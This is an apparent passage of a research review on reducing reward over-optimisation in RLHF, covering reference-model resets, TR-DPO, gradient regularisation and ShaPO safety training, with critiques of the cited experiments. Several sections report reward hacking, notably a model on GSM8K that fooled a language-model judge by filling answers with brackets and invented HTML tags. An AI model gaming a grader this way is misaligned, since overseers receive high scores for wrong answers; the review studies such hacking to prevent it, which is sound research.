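The BT loss can also fail to reflect such errors when measured on the current model's own answers. If every answer now contains an apology, the reward model that favours apologies gives each one three undeserved points, which changes neither the differences between answers nor the loss. The gold reward is therefore better evidence than the BT loss.

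A gradient can also be small because the model is confident. Suppose a model chooses between an answer with proxy reward 5 and one with proxy reward 0. The slope of its expected reward with respect to the first answer's logit is $5p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that answer's probability. The slope is 1.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.05 when $p$ is 99%, even if the first answer is a reward hack. Singh and colleagues found this overconfidence shortcut in pretraining.

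### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. Ackermann and colleagues do this every 200 training steps, so the penalty applies only to drift since the last reset. They credit the technique to Liu and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025 for a different reason. In long training runs on reasoning tasks, the KL penalty grew until it outweighed the reward.

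On paper, resets only weaken the penalty. The best model in each round multiplies the probabilities of the previous one by a factor that grows with reward:

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{k\tilde r/\beta},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward. This is also the best model for a single round with penalty $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 0.3$, for example, a reward lead of 0.3 multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 in each round and by 148 after five rounds. One round at $\beta = 0.06$ gives the same 148.

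If resets do better than a weaker penalty, the reason must lie in the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues point to the implicit gradient regularisation that Barrett and Dherin found in ordinary gradient descent. They say this regularisation usually acts late in training, so they continue each round well after the reward has levelled off. Liu and colleagues instead reset when the reward stagnated.

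### The summarisation experiment

Ackermann and colleagues used the Reddit TL;DR task with the kind of artificial judge that Gao and colleagues introduced. The judge, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, provided the gold reward. They trained the proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by this judge. They then trained language models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families with a variant of GRPO.

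For Pythia-1B, they tracked the proxy reward, the gradient norm, the sharpness, and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the model's current answers. They estimated sharpness as the largest fall in reward over 32 random nudges to the parameters. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the other three quantities fell together.

Part of this agreement comes from the way they measured sharpness. Away from a maximum, a steeper slope makes some of the random nudges lower the objective more, so the sharpness estimate rises with the gradient even if the curvature doesn't change. The fall in BT loss is more informative because it depends on the gold labels. Still, many things change as a round settles, and three curves falling together don't show that one causes another. For instance, if the model's answers became more alike, the proxy would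 have fewer differences to get wrong.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's. TR-DPO is DPO with resets.

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
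| Qwen-0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia-2.8B, but Qwen-1.5B lost half a point. The comparison is fairer than the one for logits-SAM because, for the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues searched over about as many values of $\beta$ without resets as with them. But the table has no error bars, and with resets the 1B Pythia model unexpectedly scored higher than the 2.8B one.

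The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. Resets beat the ordinary KL penalty by 0.5 points for a 0.5B Qwen model, but trailed it by 0.5 points at 1.5B and 3.6 points at 3B. Ackermann and colleagues moved on to penalising the gradient explicitly, partly because resets need many more training steps.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

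The best evidence that resets reduce over-optimisation comes from comparing proxy and gold rewards. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ and without them at $\beta = 0.06$. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar. This is expected from the algebra, because six rounds of 200 steps at $\beta = 0.3$ correspond to $\beta = 0.05$ without resets, which is close to 0.06. The gold reward was much higher with resets, so the summaries were better at a similar proxy reward.

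They also plotted the gold reward of Pythia-1B against its KL divergence from the supervised model, a comparison missing from the work on logits-SAM. None of the fixed penalties they tried matched resets. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the KL penalty did not change the relation between KL and gold reward.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a gradually weakening penalty. In round $k$ they lowered the penalty coefficient to $\beta/k$ but kept the original reference model, so each round had the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This worked better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets.

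The comparison is stricter than it looks. If the previous rounds had all reached their optimum, substituting the formula for $\pi_{k-1}$ into the objective for round $k$ would give

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}) = k\Big(\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \tfrac{\beta}{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

Resets and the weakening penalty would then have the same gradient apart from a factor of $k$, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels such factors. The difference between them must therefore come mainly from rounds that end before reaching their theoretical optimum.

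This could matter for a reason unrelated to flatness. In a real round, the model learns only from answers it generates, and it may never generate a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. After a reset, that answer still has a low probability under the new reference model, and the penalty for raising that probability is back at full strength. Under the weakening schedule, the penalty keeps shrinking. Ackermann and colleagues explain this result similarly, saying that the penalty keeps the model close to the good region found in the previous round.

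Experiments with round length give their flatness account some support. They expected longer rounds to work better because gradients keep shrinking after the reward levels off, and in runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds did generally give more gold reward for a given KL. They chose 200-step rounds because 400-step rounds took too much compute. However, longer rounds also mean fewer resets, so this test changes both the strength of the constraint and the flatness. Separating the two would take runs with the same number of resets and the same KL but different sharpness.

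### Resets in DPO

If resets worked by flattening the model's parameters in general, they should also help DPO. In the summarisation experiment, resets changed DPO's win rate by −0.4, −1.4, +1.2 and +1.8 points, an average of +0.3. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no reward model, and so no sharp peaks of proxy reward for flat training to avoid. This explanation fits their theory, although they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, logits-SAM's gains in DPO can't come from a more accurate reward model, and the case for flatness in RLHF doesn't support flatness in DPO.

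*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TR-DPO, gives a much more favourable view of it. The paper claims that resets reduce over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. It uses either a hard reset every $\tau$ steps or a soft one, which at every step moves the reference model's parameters a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the current model's.

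Gorbatovski and colleagues treat flatness as the problem. The DPO loss loses curvature as the reward margin widens. They conjecture that once a model starts assigning less probability to the preferred answers, it gets stuck because too little curvature remains to reverse the fall. Resetting the reference model returns the margin to zero and the curvature to its maximum of 0.25. They plotted the weight on the gradient, which rose after resets, but they did not plot the curvature itself.

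The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different surfaces. Ackermann and colleagues want the expected reward to be flat around a maximum. The DPO loss has no such optimum, and it flattens as the model becomes very confident on its training pairs. But a reset also restores the full downward push on rejected answers that are already unlikely, which should make squeezing worse according to Ren and Sutherland's theory. Resets also loosen the limits on overfitting. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, IPO with $\beta = 1$ settles at odds of 1.6 to 1, but after eight completed rounds with resets the odds would be 55 to 1. Neither group reports the loss on held-out pairs for DPO with resets.

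Gorbatovski and colleagues' evidence on over-optimisation comes mostly from Pythia-2.8B trained on Anthropic-HH. They varied $\beta$, measured KL divergence from the supervised model, and had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, DPO scored about the same with resets (TR-DPO) as without. At higher KL, TR-DPO reached a higher peak and got worse later than ordinary DPO. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ is no substitute for resets, and Ackermann and colleagues concluded the same for GRPO.

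At equal KL, with $\beta = 0.03$ for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO, both preferred and rejected answers were more likely under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability had moved to answers outside the data. TR-DPO still gave better answers, so a slower fall in the probability of rejected answers, which SAM also produced, need not be a drawback.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' own results are mixed on summarisation, which both groups tested. The table gives the percentages of 500 comparisons on TL;DR that TR-DPO won and lost against DPO; the rest were ties.

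| Model | Hard reset ($\tau = 512$), won / lost | Soft reset ($\alpha = 0.6$), won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 47.4 / 42.0 | 46.4 / 41.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 49.4 / 41.0 | 40.0 / 47.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 42.0 / 45.6 | 43.8 / 45.0 |

The standard error of each difference is about four points, so most of these results are compatible with no effect. The experiments with hard resets may barely have tested the idea. With the listed settings, training makes one pass through the data in batches of 128, which takes about 570 steps. That is long enough for only one reset, near the end, when the learning rate was already low.

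Gorbatovski and colleagues found much larger gains for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback with a hard reset every 32 steps. Starting from their own supervised model, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.7% with resets. Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned model, it rose from 40.3% to 42.8%, while the Arena-Hard score barely changed (32.6% and 32.4%). They took the DPO scores from earlier work rather than running DPO themselves, but this baseline doesn't seem unfairly weak, because their own runs with very slow soft resets, which are close to ordinary DPO, scored about 17%. A greater concern is that they compared reset intervals on AlpacaEval 2 itself, where an interval of 256 steps gave only 20.3%.

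The best reset interval varies a great deal. On Anthropic-HH with Pythia-2.8B, TR-DPO lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% with resets every 64 steps, but won by 42.8% to 34.6% with resets every 1,024 steps. Ackermann and colleagues don't report which interval they used for TR-DPO, so a poor choice could explain part of their negative result. Their DPO runs may also have stayed in the KL range where Gorbatovski and colleagues saw no difference either.

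## Gradient regularisation in place of the KL penalty

After trying reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues penalised the gradient explicitly and used no KL penalty. This gradient regularisation (GR) beat a KL penalty in every setting where they compared the two. It helped most when the reward came from a small language model that was easy to exploit. But nothing in GR keeps the model near its reference, and the experiments don't show how far GR-trained models drifted.

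### How an update works

The underlying algorithm is a simplified GRPO with eight answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the eight. With GR, an update runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss (the negative of the expected reward) on the sampled answers. If it is longer than 10, shorten it to 10.
2. Move the parameters from $w$ to $w + \varepsilon g_1$, where the loss is slightly higher, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Only the transformer blocks move, while the embedding layer and the output layer stay as they are.
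3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ at the new point, on the same answers with the same rewards, and clip it in the same way.
4. Return to $w$ and combine the two gradients with the finite difference of Karakida and colleagues, $g_{\text{comb}} = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2 - g_1)$.
5. Shorten the result to length 1 if it is longer, and pass it to the Adam optimiser.

The perturbation covers exactly the layers that logits-SAM does not perturb, and it is tiny. A gradient of length 1, spread over the roughly 360 million block parameters of a 0.5B model, moves a typical parameter by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Common 16-bit formats would round away nearly all of these changes, so the perturbed weights need higher precision.

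The combination in step 4 follows the pseudocode of Ackermann and colleagues. The formula in their main text has $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$, which leaves the strength of the regularisation uncertain by a factor of two. This matters most for their mathematics experiments, where $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001. Under the pseudocode, $g_1$ cancels and the update uses only $g_2$, which is SAM without normalisation, whereas under the formula the update is the average of $g_1$ and $g_2$. *Flat-RLVR* claims to be the first attempt to use SAM in the post-training of language models, but if the pseudocode is right, Ackermann and colleagues had already done so in these experiments without calling it SAM. Luo and colleagues had also applied logits-SAM to DPO.

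The instruction-following experiments went well beyond SAM. They used $\gamma = 0.03$ for a 1.5B model, which makes the combined gradient $30g_2 - 29g_1$. GR multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1+\gamma\lambda$. If the reward gets steeper as training climbs, the loss has negative curvature in that direction, and GR slows the climb. With $\lambda = -20$ and $\gamma = 0.03$ the multiplier is 0.4, so GR would slow the model considerably as it started up a sharp peak. With $\gamma = 0.001$ the multiplier is 0.98, which would barely slow it. The gains in the mathematics runs therefore imply either much larger curvatures or some other explanation.

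### What reusing the answers changes

Strictly, the second gradient should use fresh answers from the perturbed model, or weights that correct for the change in each answer's probability. Ackermann and colleagues found neither necessary in practice. Reusing the answers from the first gradient keeps GR fast, because sampling takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. In their experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step on eight GPUs. The update took 60 milliseconds without GR and 150 with it, so GR made the whole step about 1% longer. DPO does no sampling, so a second full gradient would lengthen its training by a far larger percentage.

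The shortcut also changes what GR penalises. Suppose a model chooses between an answer with reward 5 and one with reward 0, and a group of eight contains four of each. The advantages are 2.5 and −2.5. If $p$ is the probability of the better answer, the estimated slope of the reward with respect to that answer's logit is

$$\frac{4\cdot 2.5\,(1-p) + 4\cdot 2.5\,p}{8} = 1.25,$$

and $p$ has dropped out. Suppose the uphill move on the loss lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.4. The slope of the true expected reward, $5p(1-p)$, falls from 1.25 to 1.20, but the slope on the reused answers is still 1.25. So $g_2$ equals $g_1$, and GR does nothing.

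In a real language model the two gradients do differ. The perturbation changes the model's internal representations, and after the first token each answer continues from different text, so the predictions no longer cancel exactly. In the terms that Singh and colleagues used for pretraining, reusing the answers removes part of the logit path. This may well be an advantage, because it weakens the incentive to flatten the objective by becoming overconfident. Still, the penalty used in the experiments differs somewhat from the one in the theory. *Flat-RLVR* keeps the correcting weights in its analysis, which splits the curvature into two terms and treats one as negligible. When the answers are reused without weights, that neglected term is the only one left.

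### Instruction following with a learned reward

On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled pairs of answers from each supervised model. A reward model was initialised from the same supervised model and trained on these labels. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates as percentages for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

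| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| GR | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation scored 1.6 points higher than the KL penalty at the two smaller model sizes and 6.4 points higher at 3B. Extra tuning can't explain the larger gain, since Ackermann and colleagues list only one value of $\gamma$ for the 3B model but two values of $\beta$ for the KL penalty. However, the 3B gain rests on a single run.

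Each run was stopped early based on its win rate in training. The table therefore compares the models at or near their best and shows that GR reached a higher peak. It can't show how badly each method would have over-optimised with further training.

For the 1.5B model, they repeated the whole pipeline twice more, with new supervised models, reward models and tuning. Each cell gives the win rate and the training time before early stopping. The previous table shows the second run.

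| Run | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% (29.9 min) | 22.3% (32.9 min) | 28.3% (22.1 min) |
| 2 | 27.6% (41.1 min) | 27.1% (35.4 min) | 29.2% (8.5 min) |
| 3 | 38.5% (19.8 min) | 42.4% (14.8 min) | 40.2% (17.3 min) |

The choice of pipeline affected the win rate far more than the choice of method. With the same KL penalty, the win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across pipelines. Within the same pipeline, GR beat the KL penalty in all three comparisons, by 2.2 points on average, and reached its win rate sooner. If the two methods were equally good, GR would still win all three comparisons one time in eight, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

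Ackermann and colleagues conclude that GR helps most when the reward model is weak. Resets beat GR only in the third pipeline, which had the most accurate reward model, while GR led by 6.0 and 2.1 points in the other two. This fits their theory that flat maxima protect against errors in the reward, since an accurate reward model has fewer errors. However, there were only three pipelines, and they also differed in their supervised models. The pattern is less clear in the comparison with the KL penalty, where GR led by 1.7 points with the most accurate reward model and by 3.2 and 1.6 points with the others.

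A separate experiment measured the reward model's accuracy directly, by training a 0.5B model on the Reddit summarisation task with several strengths of GR and using the gold reward model to label 4,096 pairs of the current model's answers. Stronger GR gave a lower BT loss. With strong GR, the loss fell below its starting value, which never happened with a KL penalty or resets. So the reward model predicted preferences better on the trained model's answers than on the supervised model's answers it had learned from.

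This is the best evidence that GR does what the theory predicts, although the BT loss also depends on how hard the pairs are to tell apart. If GR training made the answers to a prompt differ more in quality, the same reward model would rank them more easily. The reported results also don't show whether the runs with the lowest BT loss produced the best summaries.

GR needs tuning here, as the KL penalty does. Varying $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for the 1.5B model changed performance fairly predictably. All experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but the useful value of $\gamma$ varied more. The reported best value was 0.03 at 1.5B, while the experiments used 0.003 at 3B and 0.001, without tuning, for mathematics.

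### Fooling a language-model judge

The clearest case of over-optimisation comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the problem, the correct solution, and the trained model's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The trained model also earned points for following the required format. The final answers to these problems can be checked exactly, so this check can serve as the gold measure.

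Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's instructions used similar tags to separate the model's answer from the correct solution, which may be why these additions raised the scores.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training with the judge and after training with an exact check. The 0.5B figures are means over three runs.

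| Training | 0.5B, judge | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, judge | 1.5B, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 20.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| GR | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The 1.5B model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when trained with neither GR nor the KL penalty. Both methods prevented the collapse, and accuracy ended 12 points higher with GR than with the KL penalty. At 0.5B, the KL penalty also limited the hacking, but its 3.5-point gain in accuracy is within the variation between runs, whereas GR doubled the accuracy. Even with GR, training with the judge instead of an exact check left accuracy 15 points lower at 0.5B and 8 points lower at 1.5B, though some of that loss may come from random errors in the judge's scores and not from hacking.

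Using a stronger judge is another remedy. Ackermann and colleagues also trained the 0.5B model with 3B and 4B judges, and found that GR with a weaker judge could match unregularised training with a stronger one. Training took 84 minutes with GR and the 1.5B judge, compared with 88 minutes with the 4B judge and no GR.

They also found that the gradient norm rose as the hacking began in the unregularised runs. This is consistent with hacks lying on sharp peaks, but discovering a correct method would also raise the gradient norm. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. If one answer earns 2 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 1.75, whether it uses a correct method or a trick. In the experiments with resets, the gradient norm also spiked whenever the reward began to rise quickly. A rising gradient norm is therefore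 a reason to inspect the model's answers, but it is weak evidence on its own that they are hacks.

### Rewards from exact checks

GR also helped when a program checked the answers. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy over unregularised training by 4.1 points at 0.5B and 2.8 points at 1.5B, while the KL penalty lowered it by 7.9 and 0.5 points. The reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for format. Unregularised training favoured format, while GR produced slightly lower format scores and more correct answers. On MATH, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularisation and to 57.6% with GR. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with GR. Ackermann and colleagues call this neglect of hard problems a form of reward hacking. But the check was correct on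 those problems, so the fall in test accuracy looks more like overfitting, or interference between easy and hard problems, than exploitation of a faulty reward.

Two related methods apply similar reasoning to exact rewards. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van et al., 2025) shrinks the gradient without computing a second one. It gives each token a weight that increases with the model's confidence in it, so uncertain tokens, which tend to produce large gradients, count for less. With a 3B Qwen model, the score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63. Squeezing comes from pushing down tokens that are already unlikely, and the weights also weaken that push, so the gains need not come from flatness. *Flat-RLVR* drops the KL penalty, as GR does, but reports a better chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem succeeds, with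 accuracy on a single attempt preserved.

### Drift without a KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including those that leave the reward unchanged. GR uses no reference model and instead discourages changes that make the reward more sensitive to the parameters, so it has no effect where the reward is flat. If a reward model gives the same score to answers in plain English and to answers that slip into another language, a KL penalty would discourage the model being trained from drifting from the first to the second, but GR would not.

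If GR reduces over-optimisation, it must do so by some means other than keeping the model near its reference. Ackermann and colleagues intend this, because they want training to move the model towards regions where the reward is accurate, however far those are from the reference.

They report no KL divergence for any run with GR, so they don't show how far those models moved from their starting point. Their plot of gold reward against KL divergence covers only resets and fixed KL penalties. GR may give better answers at the same KL, or make a larger KL safe, but the models trained with GR may also have moved less. In the second AlpacaFarm run, GR stopped after 8.5 minutes and the KL penalty after 41.1, so the GR model may have stayed closer to its starting point because it trained for less time. A higher learning rate for GR would tend to move it further away.

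The experiments also tested each model only on the task it was trained for. Harmful drift would be more likely to appear elsewhere, such as in a loss of general knowledge or of refusals learned earlier. The experiments also did not combine GR with a KL penalty, which a developer worried about both over-optimisation and drift might want to do.

### How fair the comparisons are

For AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method at 1.5B, choosing from 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.000005. The best value was 0.000005 for GR and 0.000003 for every other method. This is fairer than using a single inherited value, as in the logits-SAM experiments, but it means that GR's shorter training times partly reflect its higher learning rate.

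The KL penalty received less tuning in the mathematics experiments. The paper reports trying two learning rates for GR and for unregularised training but mentions no such search for the KL penalty, whose coefficient was carried over from the earlier experiments without tuning. With exact checks, the penalty apparently slowed the 0.5B model's learning. With the judge, it prevented the worst of the hacking but left accuracy barely higher than without it, perhaps because it slowed learning there too. A smaller $\beta$ might have raised accuracy, but it might also have let the hacking return.

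Unregularised training might also have done better at a lower learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün found that a 1B Pythia model rapidly over-optimised at a rate of 0.000001, which was also the lowest rate in the AlpacaFarm search. At 0.0000001 it trained stably and beat its supervised model, even without their entropy bonus. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the lower rate did not solve the problem for the 2.8B Pythia model. Still, a wider search would show how much of GR's advantage unregularised training could match at a lower rate.

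All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training labels and judged the results. This is a sensible way to measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it can't detect faults in GPT-4.1 Nano's own judgements. A model that learned to exploit those faults would count as improved. The LLM-judge experiment avoids this problem because GSM8K and MATH have exact answers, which is one more reason to give it the most weight.

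The only independent replication attempt so far seems to be a personal blog post, *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B*. It compares training on science questions with and without GR, using a Gemini model to grade factual accuracy, conciseness and format. The reward curves were nearly the same. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the model scored 64.3% before training, 64.1% after ordinary GRPO and 65.3% after GRPO with GR. These scores are averages over three trials, which typically varied by 1 to 2 points. Ordinary GRPO did not improve the model or lead to visible reward hacking, so there was little for GR to prevent.

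## ShaPO: flattening only the parameters that matter for safety

Logits-SAM perturbs the whole output layer and gradient regularisation perturbs every transformer block, whatever the parameters in them do. Sharpness-aware Preference Optimization (ShaPO) perturbs only a small set of neurons that seem to matter for safety. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, report that models trained with it rarely give unsafe answers, even to kinds of requests that were not in the training data. But many of ShaPO's best results build on a loss that was already robust, and perturbing every parameter works nearly as well as perturbing the selected ones. (*SHAPO* (2026) is a different method, for safe exploration in reinforcement learning.)

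### Fragile data and fragile optimisation

Safety training can fail when harmful requests differ from those in the training data, or when some preference labels are wrong. Most remedies change how the loss treats the data. cDPO assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong, so it doesn't train the model to be completely certain of any label. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels, and Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly.

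Yang and colleagues argue that optimisation is part of the problem, because at a sharp minimum even minor errors in the data can have large effects. In their February 2026 preprint, they conclude that data-focused methods alone cannot solve it. They make a milder claim in the abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version, where they call fragile optimisation "a complementary factor".

ShaPO's theory estimates how far the parameters can move before the loss $L$ crosses a safety threshold $L_{\text{unsafe}}$. Near a minimum this distance is about $\sqrt{2(L_{\text{unsafe}}-L)/\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, so cutting that curvature to a quarter doubles the distance. The theory doesn't directly cover new kinds of request, which change the model's input rather than its parameters. It could still be relevant to them, because a small change in a layer's input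 has the same effect on its output as some small change in its weights. However, ShaPO prepares the model for only one such weight change per batch, and the change that corresponds to an unfamiliar request may not resemble it.

### Finding the neurons

Each transformer block contains thousands of neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, its value vector $v_j$, to the model's internal state. ShaPO selects neurons before preference training starts:

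1. Run the frozen model on answers labelled safe or unsafe, and record the internal state $h$ at the final layer.
2. Train a linear probe on these states. This is a direction $p$ for which $\langle p,h\rangle$ predicts the label.
3. Score every neuron by $s_j = |\langle v_j,p\rangle|$, which is high if the neuron pushes the state strongly towards either "safe" or "unsafe".
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the highest scores.

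ShaPO selects about 4,600 of the neurons in Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 in each of its 32 blocks. The value vectors of the selected neurons make up 0.2% of the model's parameters.

To check the probe's selection, Yang and colleagues perturbed different sets of neurons in the direction that most increases the preference loss. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, those the probe ranked highest, accounted for more than 80% of the total increase, and the top 1% accounted for more than 90%. The same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. The probe therefore finds neurons to which the loss is sensitive, but these could be neurons that matter for everything the model does. Measuring how much the same perturbation harms the model's performance on ordinary text or mathematics would show whether they are specific to safety.

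Yang and colleagues also list the words closest to the probe's direction. For Llama-3.2-3B, these are mostly obscenities and words such as "immoral" and "hypocrisy". For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they are mostly code fragments and unrelated words, so it is harder to tell what the probe detects in these larger models.

### Confining the perturbation

The token-level version, ShaPO-T, applies SAM's objective to a likelihood-based loss such as DPO's:

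$$\min_w\ \max_{|\delta_S|\le\rho} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(w+\delta_S),$$

where $\delta_S$ is zero outside the selected neurons. The uphill move is $\delta_S = \rho\,g_S/|g_S|$, with $g_S$ the part of the gradient that belongs to them. ShaPO then computes the gradient at the perturbed point and uses it to update *all* the parameters. Only every fifth training step works this way, and the other four are ordinary.

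Even so, training took 89 minutes instead of 46 for Llama-3-8B and 21 instead of 16 for Pythia-2.8B. The pseudocode computes $g_S$ at every step, although only one step in five uses it, which may explain much of the extra time. Luo and colleagues measured only 2 to 3% extra time for logits-SAM.

ShaPO leaves most parameters alone because flattening the loss in every direction might suppress directions that the model needs for new domains or other abilities, which Yang and colleagues call over-regularisation. Their measurement suggests that this danger is small. To first order, perturbing all parameters raises the loss by $\rho|g|$, perturbing only the selected ones raises it by $\rho|g_S|$, and the cosine between the two perturbations is $|g_S|/|g|$. If the selected neurons account for 90% of the possible increase, the cosine is 0.9, so SAM's ordinary perturbation would already fall mostly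 on those neurons and barely move the rest.

A generalisation bound in the paper also supports perturbing only a small subspace. Its sharpness term grows with $\sqrt{d_S\lambda_{\max}/n}$, where $d_S$ is the number of perturbed parameters, $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the curvature, and $n$ is the number of training pairs. Llama-3-8B has about 19 million perturbed parameters and 30,000 training pairs, so the bound is too loose to be informative unless the curvature is tiny. The bound also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but DPO's loss has no upper limit.

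### The reward-level version

ShaPO-R is meant to repair a weakness of token-level losses, which is that the likelihood of particular words may not reflect what people prefer about an answer's meaning. It takes its target from a reward model $R$ instead of the label:

$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r[R(y_w)-R(y_l)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_R = -t\log q-(1-t)\log(1-q),$$

where $q=\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))$ is the trained model's own preference for $y_w$. The perturbation is the same as before. The score $s$ can still be a log-likelihood, so the repair changes what the model aims at but not how its own preference is measured.

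The target $t$ can let the loss treat close pairs differently from clear ones. But the experiments used $\beta_r=10$, at which a reward difference of only 0.5 gives a target of 99.3%, and the differences in the training data range over tens of points. Nearly all the targets must therefore be close to 0 or 1, so the reward model in effect relabels the pairs.

### Clean data and new domains

Yang and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of preference pairs with safety labels. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers. They used two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, to measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. To test the models on new domains, they used four other collections of harmful requests: Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, HH-RLHF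 and SaladBench.

Each cell gives two percentages: the win rate on PKU-SafeRLHF (higher is safer), then the average attack success rate in the new domains (lower is safer).

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 41.2 | 73.7 / 8.6 | 69.2 / 22.9 | 75.8 / 14.4 |
| rDPO | 46.5 / 39.7 | 81.3 / 3.3 | 82.1 / 4.0 | 82.7 / 3.2 |
| Dr.DPO | 52.7 / 23.9 | 83.8 / 1.2 | 82.5 / 2.1 | 88.9 / 1.1 |
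| ShaPO-T | 56.1 / 7.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 | 85.5 / 1.4 | 89.3 / 0.4 |
| ShaPO-R | 57.1 / 6.9 | 85.3 / 1.0 | 87.5 / 0.7 | 89.2 / 0.6 |

Most of the gap between DPO and ShaPO-T in this table comes from replacing DPO with Dr.DPO, not from adding ShaPO. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues added ShaPO to each of the five existing losses. Adding it to Dr.DPO raised the win rate by 3.48 points for Pythia-2.8B and 2.11 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The resulting scores exactly match those of ShaPO-T in the table, so the reported ShaPO-T is Dr.DPO with selective perturbation. Adding ShaPO to plain DPO raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 1.9 points.

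The same pattern is stronger in the new domains. With the DPO loss on Llama-3-8B, selective perturbation lowered the average attack success rate from 22.9% to 20.2%, while switching to Dr.DPO without perturbation lowered it to 2.1%. Changing how the loss treats the data helped far more than changing the optimisation, even though nobody had added wrong labels.

Adding ShaPO improved the results of every loss, on both models, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. With about 800 test prompts, each gain is close to its standard error of 2 to 2.5 points, but all ten comparisons showed a gain, which is unlikely to be chance. The most impressive result is for Pythia-2.8B, where adding ShaPO to Dr.DPO cut the attack success rate in new domains from 23.9% to 7.7%.

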